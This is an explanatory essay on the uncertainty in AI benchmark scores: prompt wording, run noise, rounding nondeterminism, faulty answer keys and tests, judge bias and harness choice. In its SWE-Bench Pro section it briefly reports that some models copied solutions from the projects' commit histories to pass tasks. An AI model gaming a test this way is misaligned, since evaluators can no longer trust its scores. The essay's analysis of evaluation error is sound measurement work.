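*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) tested eight reasoning models on 1,037 questions from the law school admission test, using three different prompts. One contained only a short request, one described an expert and a method for solving the problem, and one demanded a single letter as the answer. GPT-5 scored between 98.6 and 98.8 percent across the prompts. Each of the five strongest models varied by at most 0.8 points, and shuffling the answer choices changed their scores by at most 0.3 points.

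Scores this high left little room for variation, since GPT-5 made only about a dozen mistakes. But the scores of two small models, around 57 and 63 percent, also varied by no more than 1.5 points between prompts. When Ku shuffled the answers, the weaker of the two got 150 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and got 158 right that it had previously missed, so its score rose by less than a point.

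On a separate test of 77 questions, the other small model scored 53, 60 and 70 percent with the three prompts. The difference was statistically significant but disappeared on the larger set. On a short test, ordinary variation between runs can easily be mistaken for a prompt effect.

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) found more sensitivity to prompt changes. It made 15 kinds of changes to the prompts of six multiple-choice benchmarks and tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and six open models. Some changes left the text intact, while others damaged it. The typo test, for example, gave each word a 50 percent chance of being selected for typos.

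| Average score over six benchmarks, percent | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5, minimal reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 78.6 | 74.0 |
| Three rewrites of each question | 78.3 to 78.7 | 68.3 to 69.4 |
| Added persona | 77.7 | 70.0 |
| Extra spaces around punctuation | 78.5 | 70.3 |
| Typos | 74.4 | 64.7 |

Rewriting the questions hardly changed Opus 4.5's score but lowered GPT-5's by about 5 points. Ten quite different changes each lowered GPT-5's score by between 3.5 and 5.7 points, and its scores on the three rewrites were within about a point of each other. This pattern could come from a real sensitivity to wording or from something that set the original run apart from most of the others. Each condition had only one run, so the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

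Romanou and colleagues also report that a single prompt change altered the order of the six open models in 63 percent of cases, counting any swap, even between two models with almost equal scores. They attribute about half of the variance in most open models' results to prompt changes, and more than a quarter for the two commercial models. These shares are upper limits because they include run variance. The shares also describe right-or-wrong results on single items, where many changes cancel out in the average, so they do not mean that half of a benchmark score's uncertainty comes from the prompt.

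Reasoning does not reliably make models less sensitive to wording. When Opus 4.5 reasoned step by step, its average loss from the most damaging word changes fell only from 2.8 to 2.4 points. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026), a study of models that rate robots' actions, reasoning made GPT-5.1 less sensitive to paraphrases but Claude Sonnet 4.6 more sensitive.

Results also differ between kinds of tasks. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) asks models what they would attend to first in an emergency. Rewording 262 questions produced no statistically reliable shift in the behaviour of four models, but each question had its own rewording, so effects in opposite directions could cancel. *AlienBench* (2026) gives every model the same creative task, imagining a living thing on another planet. Across six wordings, the rank correlation between pairs ranged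 from 0.58 to 0.97, with a median of 0.75. Ordinary run variance probably explains part of the disagreement, since the models gave only ten answers to each new wording.

The effect has therefore shrunk to less than a point for strong reasoning models on multiple-choice questions with clear prompts. It may not be as small on other tests, such as the mathematics tests on which GLM-5.2 did worse without its developer's recommended prompt. The leading models of late 2026 may be even less sensitive than GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, which are about a year older.

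### From a spread to a standard uncertainty

An uncertainty budget uses standard deviations, so a spread, the gap between the highest and lowest scores, must be converted before it can be included. If the scores from different prompts are roughly normally distributed, the expected spread is their standard deviation multiplied by 1.69 for three prompts, 2.06 for four, 3.08 for ten and 6.07 for 500. Dividing the observed spread by the multiplier for that number of prompts gives an estimate of the standard uncertainty from using one prompt.

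For Sclar and colleagues' median spread of 7.5 points over ten formats, the result is

7.5/3.08 = 2.4 points

Suppose a model scores 70 percent on 1,000 items with one such format. The item-sampling standard error is 1.45 points, so the combined standard uncertainty is

√(2.4² + 1.45²) = 2.8 points

With a coverage factor of 2, the interval is ±5.6 points, compared with ±2.9 for item sampling alone. The ±5.6 is slightly too high, because some of the spread between formats comes from individual answers changing in both directions, which the item-sampling interval already covers. Joint experiments such as Messing's can separate the two effects. Averaging the scores from ten formats would reduce the prompt component from 2.4 to about 0.8 points.

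The same conversion gives very different results for newer models.

| Experiment | Prompts | Spread, in points | Standard uncertainty, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sclar and colleagues, median task | 10 | 7.5 | 2.4 |
| Romanou and colleagues, GPT-5, original and rewrites | 4 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Romanou and colleagues, Opus 4.5, original and rewrites | 4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Ku, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
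| Ku, GPT-5 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

These estimates are rough because they rely on only three or four prompts. The figure for GPT-5 in the second row is especially doubtful because the original wording scored well above all three rewrites, which doesn't look like a normal distribution.

The maximum spread exaggerates the typical error because it compares the highest-scoring format with the lowest-scoring one, while most formats give scores much closer to the average. It also tends to grow with the number of formats tried. For the smallest Llama 2 model, Sclar and colleagues found a median standard deviation of about 4 points over 500 formats. With that standard deviation, the expected spread would be 12 points for ten formats and 24 points for 500, but the uncertainty from picking one format at random would be 4 points in both cases.

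The 76-point figure is even more extreme because it comes from the most sensitive of hundreds of combinations of task and model. It is a useful warning that a prompt format can make a test fail completely, but it is about 30 times too large as an estimate of the error in an ordinary score.

### Mistakes to correct and choices to allow for

One could object that a prompt that lowers a model's score is a mistake. Under JCGM's guide, laboratories should correct known effects and leave mistakes out of the uncertainty, so on this view the evaluator should find a good prompt and report the score without widening the interval.

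This is right for many of the largest effects. Gemma 2's spread of 65 points on ARC-Challenge came mostly from the scoring method, and no sensible error bar would make the lower scores useful. In Romanou and colleagues' programming test, models copied split words from the prompt into their code, which then failed to run. Typos in general belong in a separate robustness test unless the score is meant to cover careless users. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that typos reduced GPT-4o's accuracy on 100 school mathematics problems from 90 to 70 percent. That drop is useful to know about, but it isn't an error in the original score.

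The objection is weaker when several prompts are all reasonable. A correction requires a right value, and Sclar and colleagues found no format that was right for every model. When one format beat another with one model, it also did so with a second model in only 56 to 61 percent of cases, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Any fixed prompt will therefore favour some models. Choosing the best prompt for each model avoids this but rewards the developer who tries the most prompts.

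The right treatment also depends on the measurand. A publisher who prints the exact prompt and claims only "accuracy with this prompt" has no prompt uncertainty to report. But most readers want to know how well the model does with sensible prompts in general, and the one tested is only a sample of those. The best rule is to correct any prompt that a competent evaluator would reject, and to include the variation in scores among acceptable prompts in the uncertainty.

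### Run noise and item noise

Repeating a test with the same prompt shows only the variance between runs. Wang calls this "prediction noise" and calls the variation between items "data noise". Wang measured both on many benchmarks, using more than 100,000 pairs of models.

A model's success rates on individual items often resemble a beta distribution with parameters p and 1 − p, where p is the model's average accuracy. Many items have success rates near 0 or 1, and fewer fall in between. The variance of this distribution is p(1 − p)/2, which is half of the total variance when the model answers each item once, and run variance makes up the other half.

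When an evaluator compares two models of similar accuracy, their run variances add up to p(1 − p). Their item variances largely cancel, so the variance of the difference is close to that of one model's score:

SE(A − B) ≈ SE(A)

This gives readers a shortcut if both models answered the same items once. A score of 90 percent on 198 items has a standard error of 2.1 points, so a lead of less than about 4.2 points is not significant.

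On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Wang had about 1,000 answers to each problem from each model. When two models were compared, the standard error from the items was typically less than half of that from the runs. For two models trained from the same starting point and tested on SWE-bench Verified, the standard error from the items was about a sixth of that from the runs. Averaging 36 answers per task would reduce the total standard error of that comparison to about a quarter of its value with one answer per task.

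The split between run noise and item noise depends on the temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, run noise was larger at temperature 0.8 and item noise was larger at 0.2, but the total hardly changed. This supports Miller's advice against lowering the temperature to get a smaller error bar.

Wang criticises the paper that introduced Terminal-Bench because its confidence intervals account for variation between runs but not for the choice of tasks, and the benchmark has fewer than 100 tasks.

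Changing the random seed used in training is a different experiment because it produces a new model. The resulting variation in scores matters to researchers who compare training methods, but not for the score of a released model. A change of seed can also affect many test items at once. On one of Wang's tests, models that differed only in their training seed had significantly different scores more often than expected by chance.

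### Why identical settings can give different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At temperatures above zero, the software draws each token at random from the probabilities the model calculates, so answers differ between runs. At temperature zero, it always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. This should give the same answer every time, but rounding errors can change which token is most probable.

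Most models calculate in a 16-bit number format called BF16, in which the order of addition can change the result. BF16 can represent 1 and 1.0078 but nothing in between. Adding 0.0016 and 0.0027 gives 0.0043, and adding 1 to that gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1.

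Graphics processors (GPUs) add long lists of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the type and number of processors and on the batch size, which is the number of requests processed together. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the model assigned "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent on one configuration. On another, "have" was slightly more likely, at 46.65 percent against 46.64 percent for "know". Once two answers differ by a word, each later token depends on different earlier text, so the answers can end in different solutions.

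Yuan and colleagues ran four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size, always with greedy decoding. For a small DeepSeek reasoning model, more than 90 percent of the answers on MATH500 diverged at some point across these combinations. Only 2.2 percent did in FP32, a 32-bit format that rounds much more finely.

The paper's figure of "up to 9%" is the standard deviation of this model's accuracy over the 12 combinations, not the largest difference between them. It comes from AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, so each answer is worth 3.3 points. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the standard deviation was between 0.8 and 1.6 points for the four models. The two models that did not use long reasoning varied by less than 2 points even on AIME.

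A standard deviation of 9 points is about as much as chance could produce on 30 independent problems. If a model had an even chance on each one, its score would vary by

√(0.25/30) = 0.091

or 9.1 points. With only 12 scores, the estimate is itself uncertain by about a fifth. It suggests that rounding affected this model's results about as much as drawing new random answers would have.

The usual item-sampling interval already covers this variation, as long as rounding affects each item independently. An evaluator who makes a claim about only the tested items and assumes that temperature zero removes all run variance will wrongly report an error bar of zero. Averaging over runs also reduces the variation. With 64 randomly sampled answers per problem, the standard deviation between configurations on AIME fell below 0.9 points for all four models in BF16.

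Outside evaluators usually cannot control the hardware. A provider may process one user's request in a batch with others', so the batch size can change from minute to minute. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes an existing method that keeps the order of addition the same for every batch size. That method makes matrix multiplication about 20 percent slower and works only within one type of GPU. The paper proposes another method that gives identical results across GPU types.

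Exact repeatability makes it easier to check someone else's result, but it does not make the score more accurate. Like a fixed random seed, it preserves one of the answers the model could have given to each item. The score still depends partly on which answers chance produced, and repeating the test no longer shows how much it would vary with others.

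## Errors from judges, answer keys and test suites

A grader can fail a correct answer or pass a wrong one. This happens when an answer key contains a wrong answer, or when a suite of software tests misses a bug or checks for something not mentioned in the task. A judge can be biased towards long answers, for example, or grade the same answer differently on different occasions. The usual interval covers random slips, because they add to the scatter of the scores, but it doesn't cover a tendency to err in one direction.

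### From the observed score to the true one

Let θ be the share of a model's answers that are truly correct. The false-pass rate, f, is the share of wrong answers that the grader passes, and the false-fail rate, g, is the share of correct answers that it fails. The observed score is then

observed = θ(1 − g) + (1 − θ)f

and solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (observed − f)/(1 − f − g)

Epidemiologists have used this formula since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. In their main example, a judge passes 30 percent of wrong answers and fails 10 percent of correct ones. This judge scores models too high if their true accuracy is below 75 percent and too low if it is above. It also shrinks the differences between models, so a true gap of 10 points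 appears as 6.

Suppose a judge with lower error rates passes 760 of 1,000 answers. To check it, the evaluator collects 200 other answers that people have already graded, 100 of them correct and 100 wrong. The judge fails 10 of the correct answers and passes 20 of the wrong ones, so

θ = (0.76 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20 − 0.10) = 0.80

The corrected score is 80 percent. However, f and g are themselves estimates from small samples, and JCGM's guide requires the uncertainty of a correction to go into the result. The variance formula that Lee and colleagues use has one term for each estimated quantity:

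u²(θ) = [observed(1 − observed)/n + (1 − θ)²f(1 − f)/m(wrong) + θ²g(1 − g)/m(correct)]/(1 − f − g)²

Here n is the number of answers that only the judge graded, and the two m's are the numbers of wrong and correct answers in the human-graded sample.

| Component | Basis | Contribution, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's pass rate | 1,000 answers | 1.9 |
| False-pass rate | 100 wrong answers | 1.1 |
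| False-fail rate | 100 correct answers | 3.4 |
| Combined standard uncertainty | Square root of the sum of squares | 4.1 |

The 95 percent interval is 80 ± 8.0. Without the correction, the evaluator would have reported 76 ± 2.6, an interval that does not contain 80. The correction removes a bias of 4 points but makes the interval three times as wide. Having the judge grade more answers would reduce only the first component, so the combined uncertainty could not fall below 3.6 points.

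In simulations with 1,000 test answers and 200 human-graded ones, Lee and colleagues found that uncorrected intervals almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few values where the two kinds of error canceled. The corrected intervals contained it about 95 percent of the time.

### Wrong answer keys

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes a multiple-choice test that inherited mistakes from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For one problem, the key gives 150, but the correct answer is 240, which is not among the options. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) found answer keys that treat depreciation at a constant rate as if the value fell by the same amount each year instead of the same percentage. It also gives the example of a grader that accepts "4" but rejects "4.00".

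*From Small to Large* (2026) estimates how faulty answer keys affected the scores of twelve models on medical questions. Claude Opus 5.5 checked the keys to 612 questions: 445 that had divided the four leading models, 107 that all twelve models had missed, and a random sample of 60 that all twelve had solved. Claude saw the question, the choices and the key, but none of the models' answers. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the published key, then checked every key that Claude had flagged as faulty and agreed with 125 of the flags.

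Removing those 125 questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three points. The ranking stayed the same, except that two DeepSeek models that had tied at 86.83 percent now scored 89.87 and 89.56. The 125 are a fifth of the questions checked, but most of that sample had caused trouble, so the error rate in the whole test is probably much lower. The reviewers were also AI models, which may share some mistakes with the models they were checking. But they did not always side with the majority. They rejected the key in only 59 of the 94 cases where no model had matched it and at least eight had agreed on another answer.

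Error rates seem to be higher on very difficult tests, perhaps because few people can check the answers. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, which typically take a researcher several hours each. In May 2026 a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), the June update corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42 percent of the original 350. Humanity's Last Exam, another very difficult test, consists of expert-level academic questions. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a revised version, cites a July 2025 estimate that about 30 percent of the original exam's chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong.

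Correcting an answer key can also change a ranking. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) cites an audit of tests in which models turn questions into database queries. In that audit, repairing the questions and reference answers changed the ranking of the methods.

### Tests that reject correct programs

SWE-bench Verified measures whether a model can fix reported problems in open-source software. The grader runs hidden tests that the project's developers wrote for their own fix. In 2024 OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 candidate problems and kept 500, partly to exclude problems whose tests would reject valid solutions.

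Many such tests remained. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published in February, at least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4 percent, or 82 tasks:

- In 49 tasks, the tests enforced details of the implementation that the description did not specify. One suite imports a function called get_annotation, so a solution that works but has no function of that name fails.
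- In 26 tasks, the tests checked for functions that the description did not mention. One task came from a change that fixed three bugs, but it describes only one of them.
- The other 7 tasks had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4 percent figure applies only to the audited tasks. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4 percent of the full benchmark of 500, and this is a minimum because the audit did not cover the other 362. Since o3 consistently solved those 362, their tests must accept at least one solution, but the tests could also accept wrong ones.

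OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement and then found similar faults there. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks to be broken (27.4 percent of the 731), while experienced engineers counted 249 (34.1 percent). OpenAI put the share at about 30 percent and withdrew its recommendation. The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a project whose "is not one of" operator behaved exactly like "is one of". The benchmark copied the old tests, which expect the wrong result, so a model that follows the instructions correctly will fail.

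A benchmark's publisher should repair or remove faulty tasks and rescore the models. This corrects the bias from those tasks, but reviewers may disagree about which tasks are faulty, as they did here. An evaluator could rescore the models using each of the two lists of faulty tasks and enter the difference in the uncertainty budget as a Type B component.

### Tests that pass work people would reject

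In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 patches written by AI agents and 47 written by people, without knowing which were which. The projects had accepted all 47 human patches years before, but the maintainers accepted only 68 percent of them in this review, so METR divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68. The adjusted rates were still on average 24.2 points below the agents' scores from the automatic tests, with a standard error of 2.7 points.

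METR acknowledges that this standard error leaves out the uncertainty of the adjustment. The 68 percent figure comes from only 47 patches, so its standard uncertainty is 6.8 points. Including that uncertainty would raise the standard error of the gap to a little over 4 points, still far too small to explain the gap.

It is less clear that the tests were wrong, because the maintainers rejected many patches for poor style even though the code may have fixed the problem. Those patches are false passes if the measurand is the share of patches that a project would use, but not if it is the share of problems fixed.

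METR found few errors in the other direction. For 27 problems, maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests, and they found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid patch. The apparent conflict with OpenAI's audit may partly reflect the small sample, since the Wilson interval for one in 27 is 1 to 18 percent. The two studies also measured different things. METR's maintainers judged patches that agents had written, many of which could have been wrong anyway, while OpenAI's engineers looked for tests that would reject a correct solution if a model produced one.

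### Scores near the ceiling

Under the formula, a perfect model (θ = 1) scores only 1 − g. If no model could pass the 82 faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the highest possible score would be 83.6 percent. The best published score at the time of the audit was 80.9 percent, so there seemed to be less than 3 points left to gain.

Models can still pass some faulty tasks. OpenAI found that its GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests require an edit_only parameter that the task description does not specify. The model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the release notes of a later version of the software.

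A model that scored 80.9 percent could therefore have passed none of the faulty tasks and 97 percent of the other 418, or 31 of the faulty tasks and only 89 percent of the others. The item-sampling interval would be the same in both cases. Close to the ceiling, a higher score may show only that a model has memorised more of the benchmark.

The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had reached 80.3 percent, or about 587 tasks, but the audit left only 482 to 531 tasks that were not broken. The best model must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks, or 105 if the engineers were right. Some of these passes probably happened because weak tests accepted incomplete solutions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

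The correction formula fails here. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports an audit in which Datacurve took 30 random tasks from SWE-Bench Pro and had a judge check the solutions of ten model configurations. The benchmark's tests passed 8.5 percent of wrong solutions and failed 24 percent of correct ones. With these rates a perfect model would score 76 percent, and correcting the best score gives

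(0.803 − 0.085)/(1 − 0.085 − 0.24) = 1.06

or 106 percent, which is impossible. The rates come from only 30 tasks, and a model that has seen the solutions will fail fewer faulty tests than the models in the audit did. Error rates measured on one group of models may not apply to another.

The reported error bar does not reflect errors in the answer key. A score of 97 percent on 500 items has an item-sampling standard error of 0.8 points, but if 3 percent of the keys are wrong, the model may have answered every question correctly.

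### Judges who favour particular models

Comparing two models on the same items does not cancel a judge's preference for one of them, and judges differ in which models they prefer. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured these differences with about 350,000 judgments of 42 systems (14 models, each with three prompt configurations). Nine judges graded each answer three times on a scale from 0 to 5. The questions came from MT-Bench, Arena-Hard, AlpacaEval 2 and a set of questions that Anand selected because systems' scores on them differed widely.

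In Anand's model, each score is the sum of an overall average, separate effects for the system, the item and the judge, effects for each combination of these, and random variation between runs. In a comparison of two systems on the same items and judges, the separate item and judge effects cancel. What remains is the error variance

σ²(error) = σ²(system × item)/n(items) + σ²(system × judge)/n(judges) + σ²(system × item × judge)/(n(items) × n(judges)) + σ²(runs)/(n(items) × n(judges) × n(runs))

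The system × judge term describes how much a judge favours or dislikes a particular system across all items. It is divided by the number of judges but not the number of items, so with a single judge it keeps its full size however long the test is. It is a shared offset like the one in JCGM's annex E, but each system has its own, so subtracting one system's score from another's doesn't cancel it.

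The smallest significant difference between two systems at the 95 percent level is 1.96√(2σ²(error)), where σ²(error) is the error variance of a system's score. On MT-Bench with one judge, this threshold is 0.63 points with 30 items and 0.54 with all 80. Anand's variance components imply that it would still be about 0.47 with unlimited items, but only about 0.37 with five judges and 30 items.

Anand also calculates reliability, the share of the variance in systems' average scores that comes from real differences between them. A common minimum is 0.8. The table's last two columns show the highest reliability one judge could reach with unlimited items.

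| Items from | Smallest detectable difference, 30 items and one judge | Reliability limit, all nine judges | Reliability limit, six current judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.63 | 0.600 | 0.798 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.58 | 0.706 | 0.829 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.71 | 0.792 | 0.918 |
| Anand's own set | 1.24 | 0.746 | 0.929 |

The nine judges included a deliberately weak model, an outdated one, and a duplicate of another judge run through a different provider. Anand's main result uses only the six current judges. With these, a single judge is reliable enough on three of the four sets. On MT-Bench, reaching a reliability of 0.8 with 30 items would take five judges.

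Resampling only the items, as many evaluators do, gave intervals of ±0.34 to ±0.49 points. The smallest detectable differences were 1.3 to 2.8 times as large. This is direct evidence that the usual error bars are too narrow for tests scored by judges. The factor is probably smaller with current judges, because the comparison used all nine judges, not only the current ones.

Anand also collected 17 improvements on MT-Bench from published papers. Their median was 0.17 points on the 0-to-5 scale, and all were below the detectable difference. The improvements may still be real, because researchers often compare two versions of one model, whose answers may be so similar that judges favour both equally. Anand's estimate comes from a much more varied group.

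Reliability depended heavily on how the judge was questioned. With MT-Bench's own instructions, scale and reference answers, the number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.8 fell from 18 to 3. In a smaller experiment, four judges chose the better of two answers instead of grading them, and the reliability limit for one judge rose to 0.986. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. Running each comparison in both orders, as Arena-Hard does, removes this bias.

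Repeated grading can also make judges look more consistent than they are. In Anand's study, 99.8 percent of the repeated requests at first returned a stored copy of the earlier grade, so the variance between runs appeared to be zero.

Adding more judges cannot average out a preference they all share. Answer length explained 13 to 17 percent of the variance between systems on the public benchmarks, possibly because judges prefer longer answers. On SummEval, a set of text summaries that experts rated, using more judges and items raised reliability from 0.71 to 0.96, but rank correlation with the experts' ratings rose only from 0.60 to 0.71.

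### What human grades can correct

A sample of human grades can reveal a bias that all the judges share. Evaluators can use the formula with false passes and false fails, or they can use prediction-powered inference. In the second method, people grade a random sample of the answers. The evaluator subtracts the judge's grade from the human grade for each sampled answer, then adds the average difference to the judge's overall average. The table applies both methods to the earlier example, in which the judge's grades gave an accuracy of 76 percent and the true accuracy was 80 percent. The last row uses only the human grades.

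| Method | Human grades | Expected score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | None | 76 | ±2.6 |
| False-pass and false-fail correction | 100 correct and 100 wrong answers | 80 | ±8.0 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 200 random answers | 80 | ±5.5 |
| People alone | 200 random answers | 80 | ±5.5 |

In this example the judge adds almost nothing to the human grades. A judge that made fewer errors would help more. *PRECISE* (2026), which uses prediction-powered inference to evaluate search results, suggests that Claude 3 Haiku gave slightly larger standard errors than Claude 3 Sonnet because Haiku separated relevant from irrelevant results less clearly.

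Tests on real data give similar results. Lee and colleagues corrected a judge's verdicts on Chatbot Arena votes for six older models, using a tenth of the votes as the human-graded sample. The intervals contained the true win rate 95 to 99 percent of the time, but they were wide, at ±9 to ±13 points. For all seven judges they tested on this data, the human votes alone would have been more precise. On AlpacaEval, an easier task for the judge, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough that the corrected score was more precise than the human votes alone for some models.

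In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had eight models judge one another's answers on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with a known key. Only 6 of the 56 pairings needed fewer human grades to correct the judge than to grade a random sample directly, even with unlimited model judgments. On MMMU-Pro, which includes images, no pairing did.

A judge's overall accuracy is a poor guide to its usefulness here. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84 percent of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but correcting its verdicts took four times as many human grades as working without a judge. GPT-5.5 answers about 81 percent of the questions correctly, so a judge that marked every answer correct would be nearly as accurate. Choi and colleagues got better results by grouping answers by the model's stated confidence and having people grade a sample from each group. With 200 human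 grades, this method's typical error for GPT-5.5 was 2.5 points, compared with about 2.8 for a simple random sample.

The false-pass and false-fail correction can reuse human grades from an earlier test even when the new model is more or less accurate than the earlier one. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, prediction-powered inference became biased when the share of correct answers in the human-graded sample differed from that in the test, while the correction did not. But reusing grades works only if the judge makes errors at the same rates for both models. Anand's system × judge term suggests that these rates often differ, so an evaluator comparing two models needs some human grades for each.

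## Harnesses, settings and what a benchmark leaves undefined

In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of unfamiliar puzzle games, with a harness (the software connecting the model to the test) adapted to OpenAI's models. With the standard harness it scored 70.3 percent. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), quotes both figures from ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test. The run with the adapted harness also cost less, at $4,100 against $24,200. The model and the test were the same, so the harness accounted for the difference of about 30 points. An interval based on item sampling would not have accounted for this effect.

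### Two harnesses for the same games

In each ARC-AGI-3 game, the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score is based on how many actions the player takes compared with how many human players needed. The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward any notes it chooses to write. The other harness, Provider Adapter, uses features that the model's developer designed. For OpenAI's models, it preserves the hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the conversation when it gets long (OpenAI calls this compaction).

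ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for an earlier model at six levels of reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much a model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness, percent | Provider Adapter, percent | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 59.8 |
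| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 61.5 |

Reasoning effort changed the score by up to 45 points with the standard harness but by only 3 with the adapter, where scores had little room to rise. An evaluator therefore can't correct for effort without knowing the harness. With the standard harness, the model did better with no reasoning than with a little. Differences of a point or so in the adapter column may be variation between runs, because ARC Prize uses a single run for each result.

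OpenAI had found the likely cause of the gap a few months earlier, when it investigated the poor results of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. Keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised the score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent and cut the model's output to about a sixth.

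The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3 percent with Sol's official score of 7.8 percent, which comes from a different set of games. On the same games, the gain was about threefold, not the nearly fivefold this comparison suggests. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, gives the harness too much credit for GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same two features in July and still scored far below 100 percent, so the newer model must have contributed a good deal.

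*MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of agents on medical tasks, has a formula for dividing the credit. It treats each score as a sum:

score = overall average + model effect + harness effect + interaction + run variation

The interaction is large if a harness suits some models better than others. The study defines the harness share as the part of the total variance that comes from the harness effect and the interaction together.

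GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model than GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 98.2 percent with the adapter and 54.9 percent with the standard harness. Across the two models' four scores, the harness accounts for 92 percent of the variance, the model for 5 percent and their interaction for 3 percent, so the harness share is 95 percent. Because there is only one result for each combination of model and harness, the interaction also includes any variation between runs.

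### Harnesses for coding agents

ARC-AGI-3 may be an extreme case, because a model without access to its earlier reasoning can hardly learn a game. The evidence is more mixed for programming tests, where researchers usually call the agent's part of the harness a scaffold.

Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that switching the harness on SWE-bench Verified changed the score by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites larger gaps on a smaller version of the benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68 percent of the tasks with SWE-Agent, a harness built for programming, but 34 percent with a general-purpose one, and GPT-5 at medium effort fell from 46 to 12 percent. These are striking examples in a paper that argues for disclosure, so they are a poor guide to the typical gap.

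*Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) analyses the public SWE-bench leaderboard. For models listed with at least two harnesses, the median gap between a model's highest and lowest scores was 15.6 points. For harnesses listed with at least two models, the median gap was 12.0 points. Scores therefore varied more across harnesses than across models. The harnesses may not have caused the larger variation, as the paper acknowledges, because nobody assigned them to models at random, and a team with a good harness may also have put more work into everything else. The paper also fits separate model and harness effects to 20 scores. The fit accounts for 99 percent of their variance, but this is less impressive given that it has 16 free parameters.

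In five cases on the leaderboard, a team submitted the same model and harness more than once. The median range of scores in these cases was 5.4 points, but one combination solved 198 of 500 tasks, then 277, then 314. Harnesses change between versions even when their names stay the same.

A controlled experiment can still mislead if it is small. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) ran three models with four harnesses on 15 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. GPT-4o solved ten tasks with the best harness and six with the worst, a drop of 27 percentage points. An exact paired test on that difference gives p = 0.125 at best, which assumes that the worst harness solved no task the best one missed. When the researchers repeated one run with identical settings, the score rose from 73 to 87 percent. The best evidence for a real effect is that the same harness came last for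 all three models.

The strongest counterexample is *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), which tested three models with several harnesses on 642 tasks. The task explained 32 percent of the variance in whether a run succeeded, the model 2.7 percent and the harness only 0.3 percent. The choice of harness mainly affected the number of tokens used. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task with one harness and 2.6 million with another.

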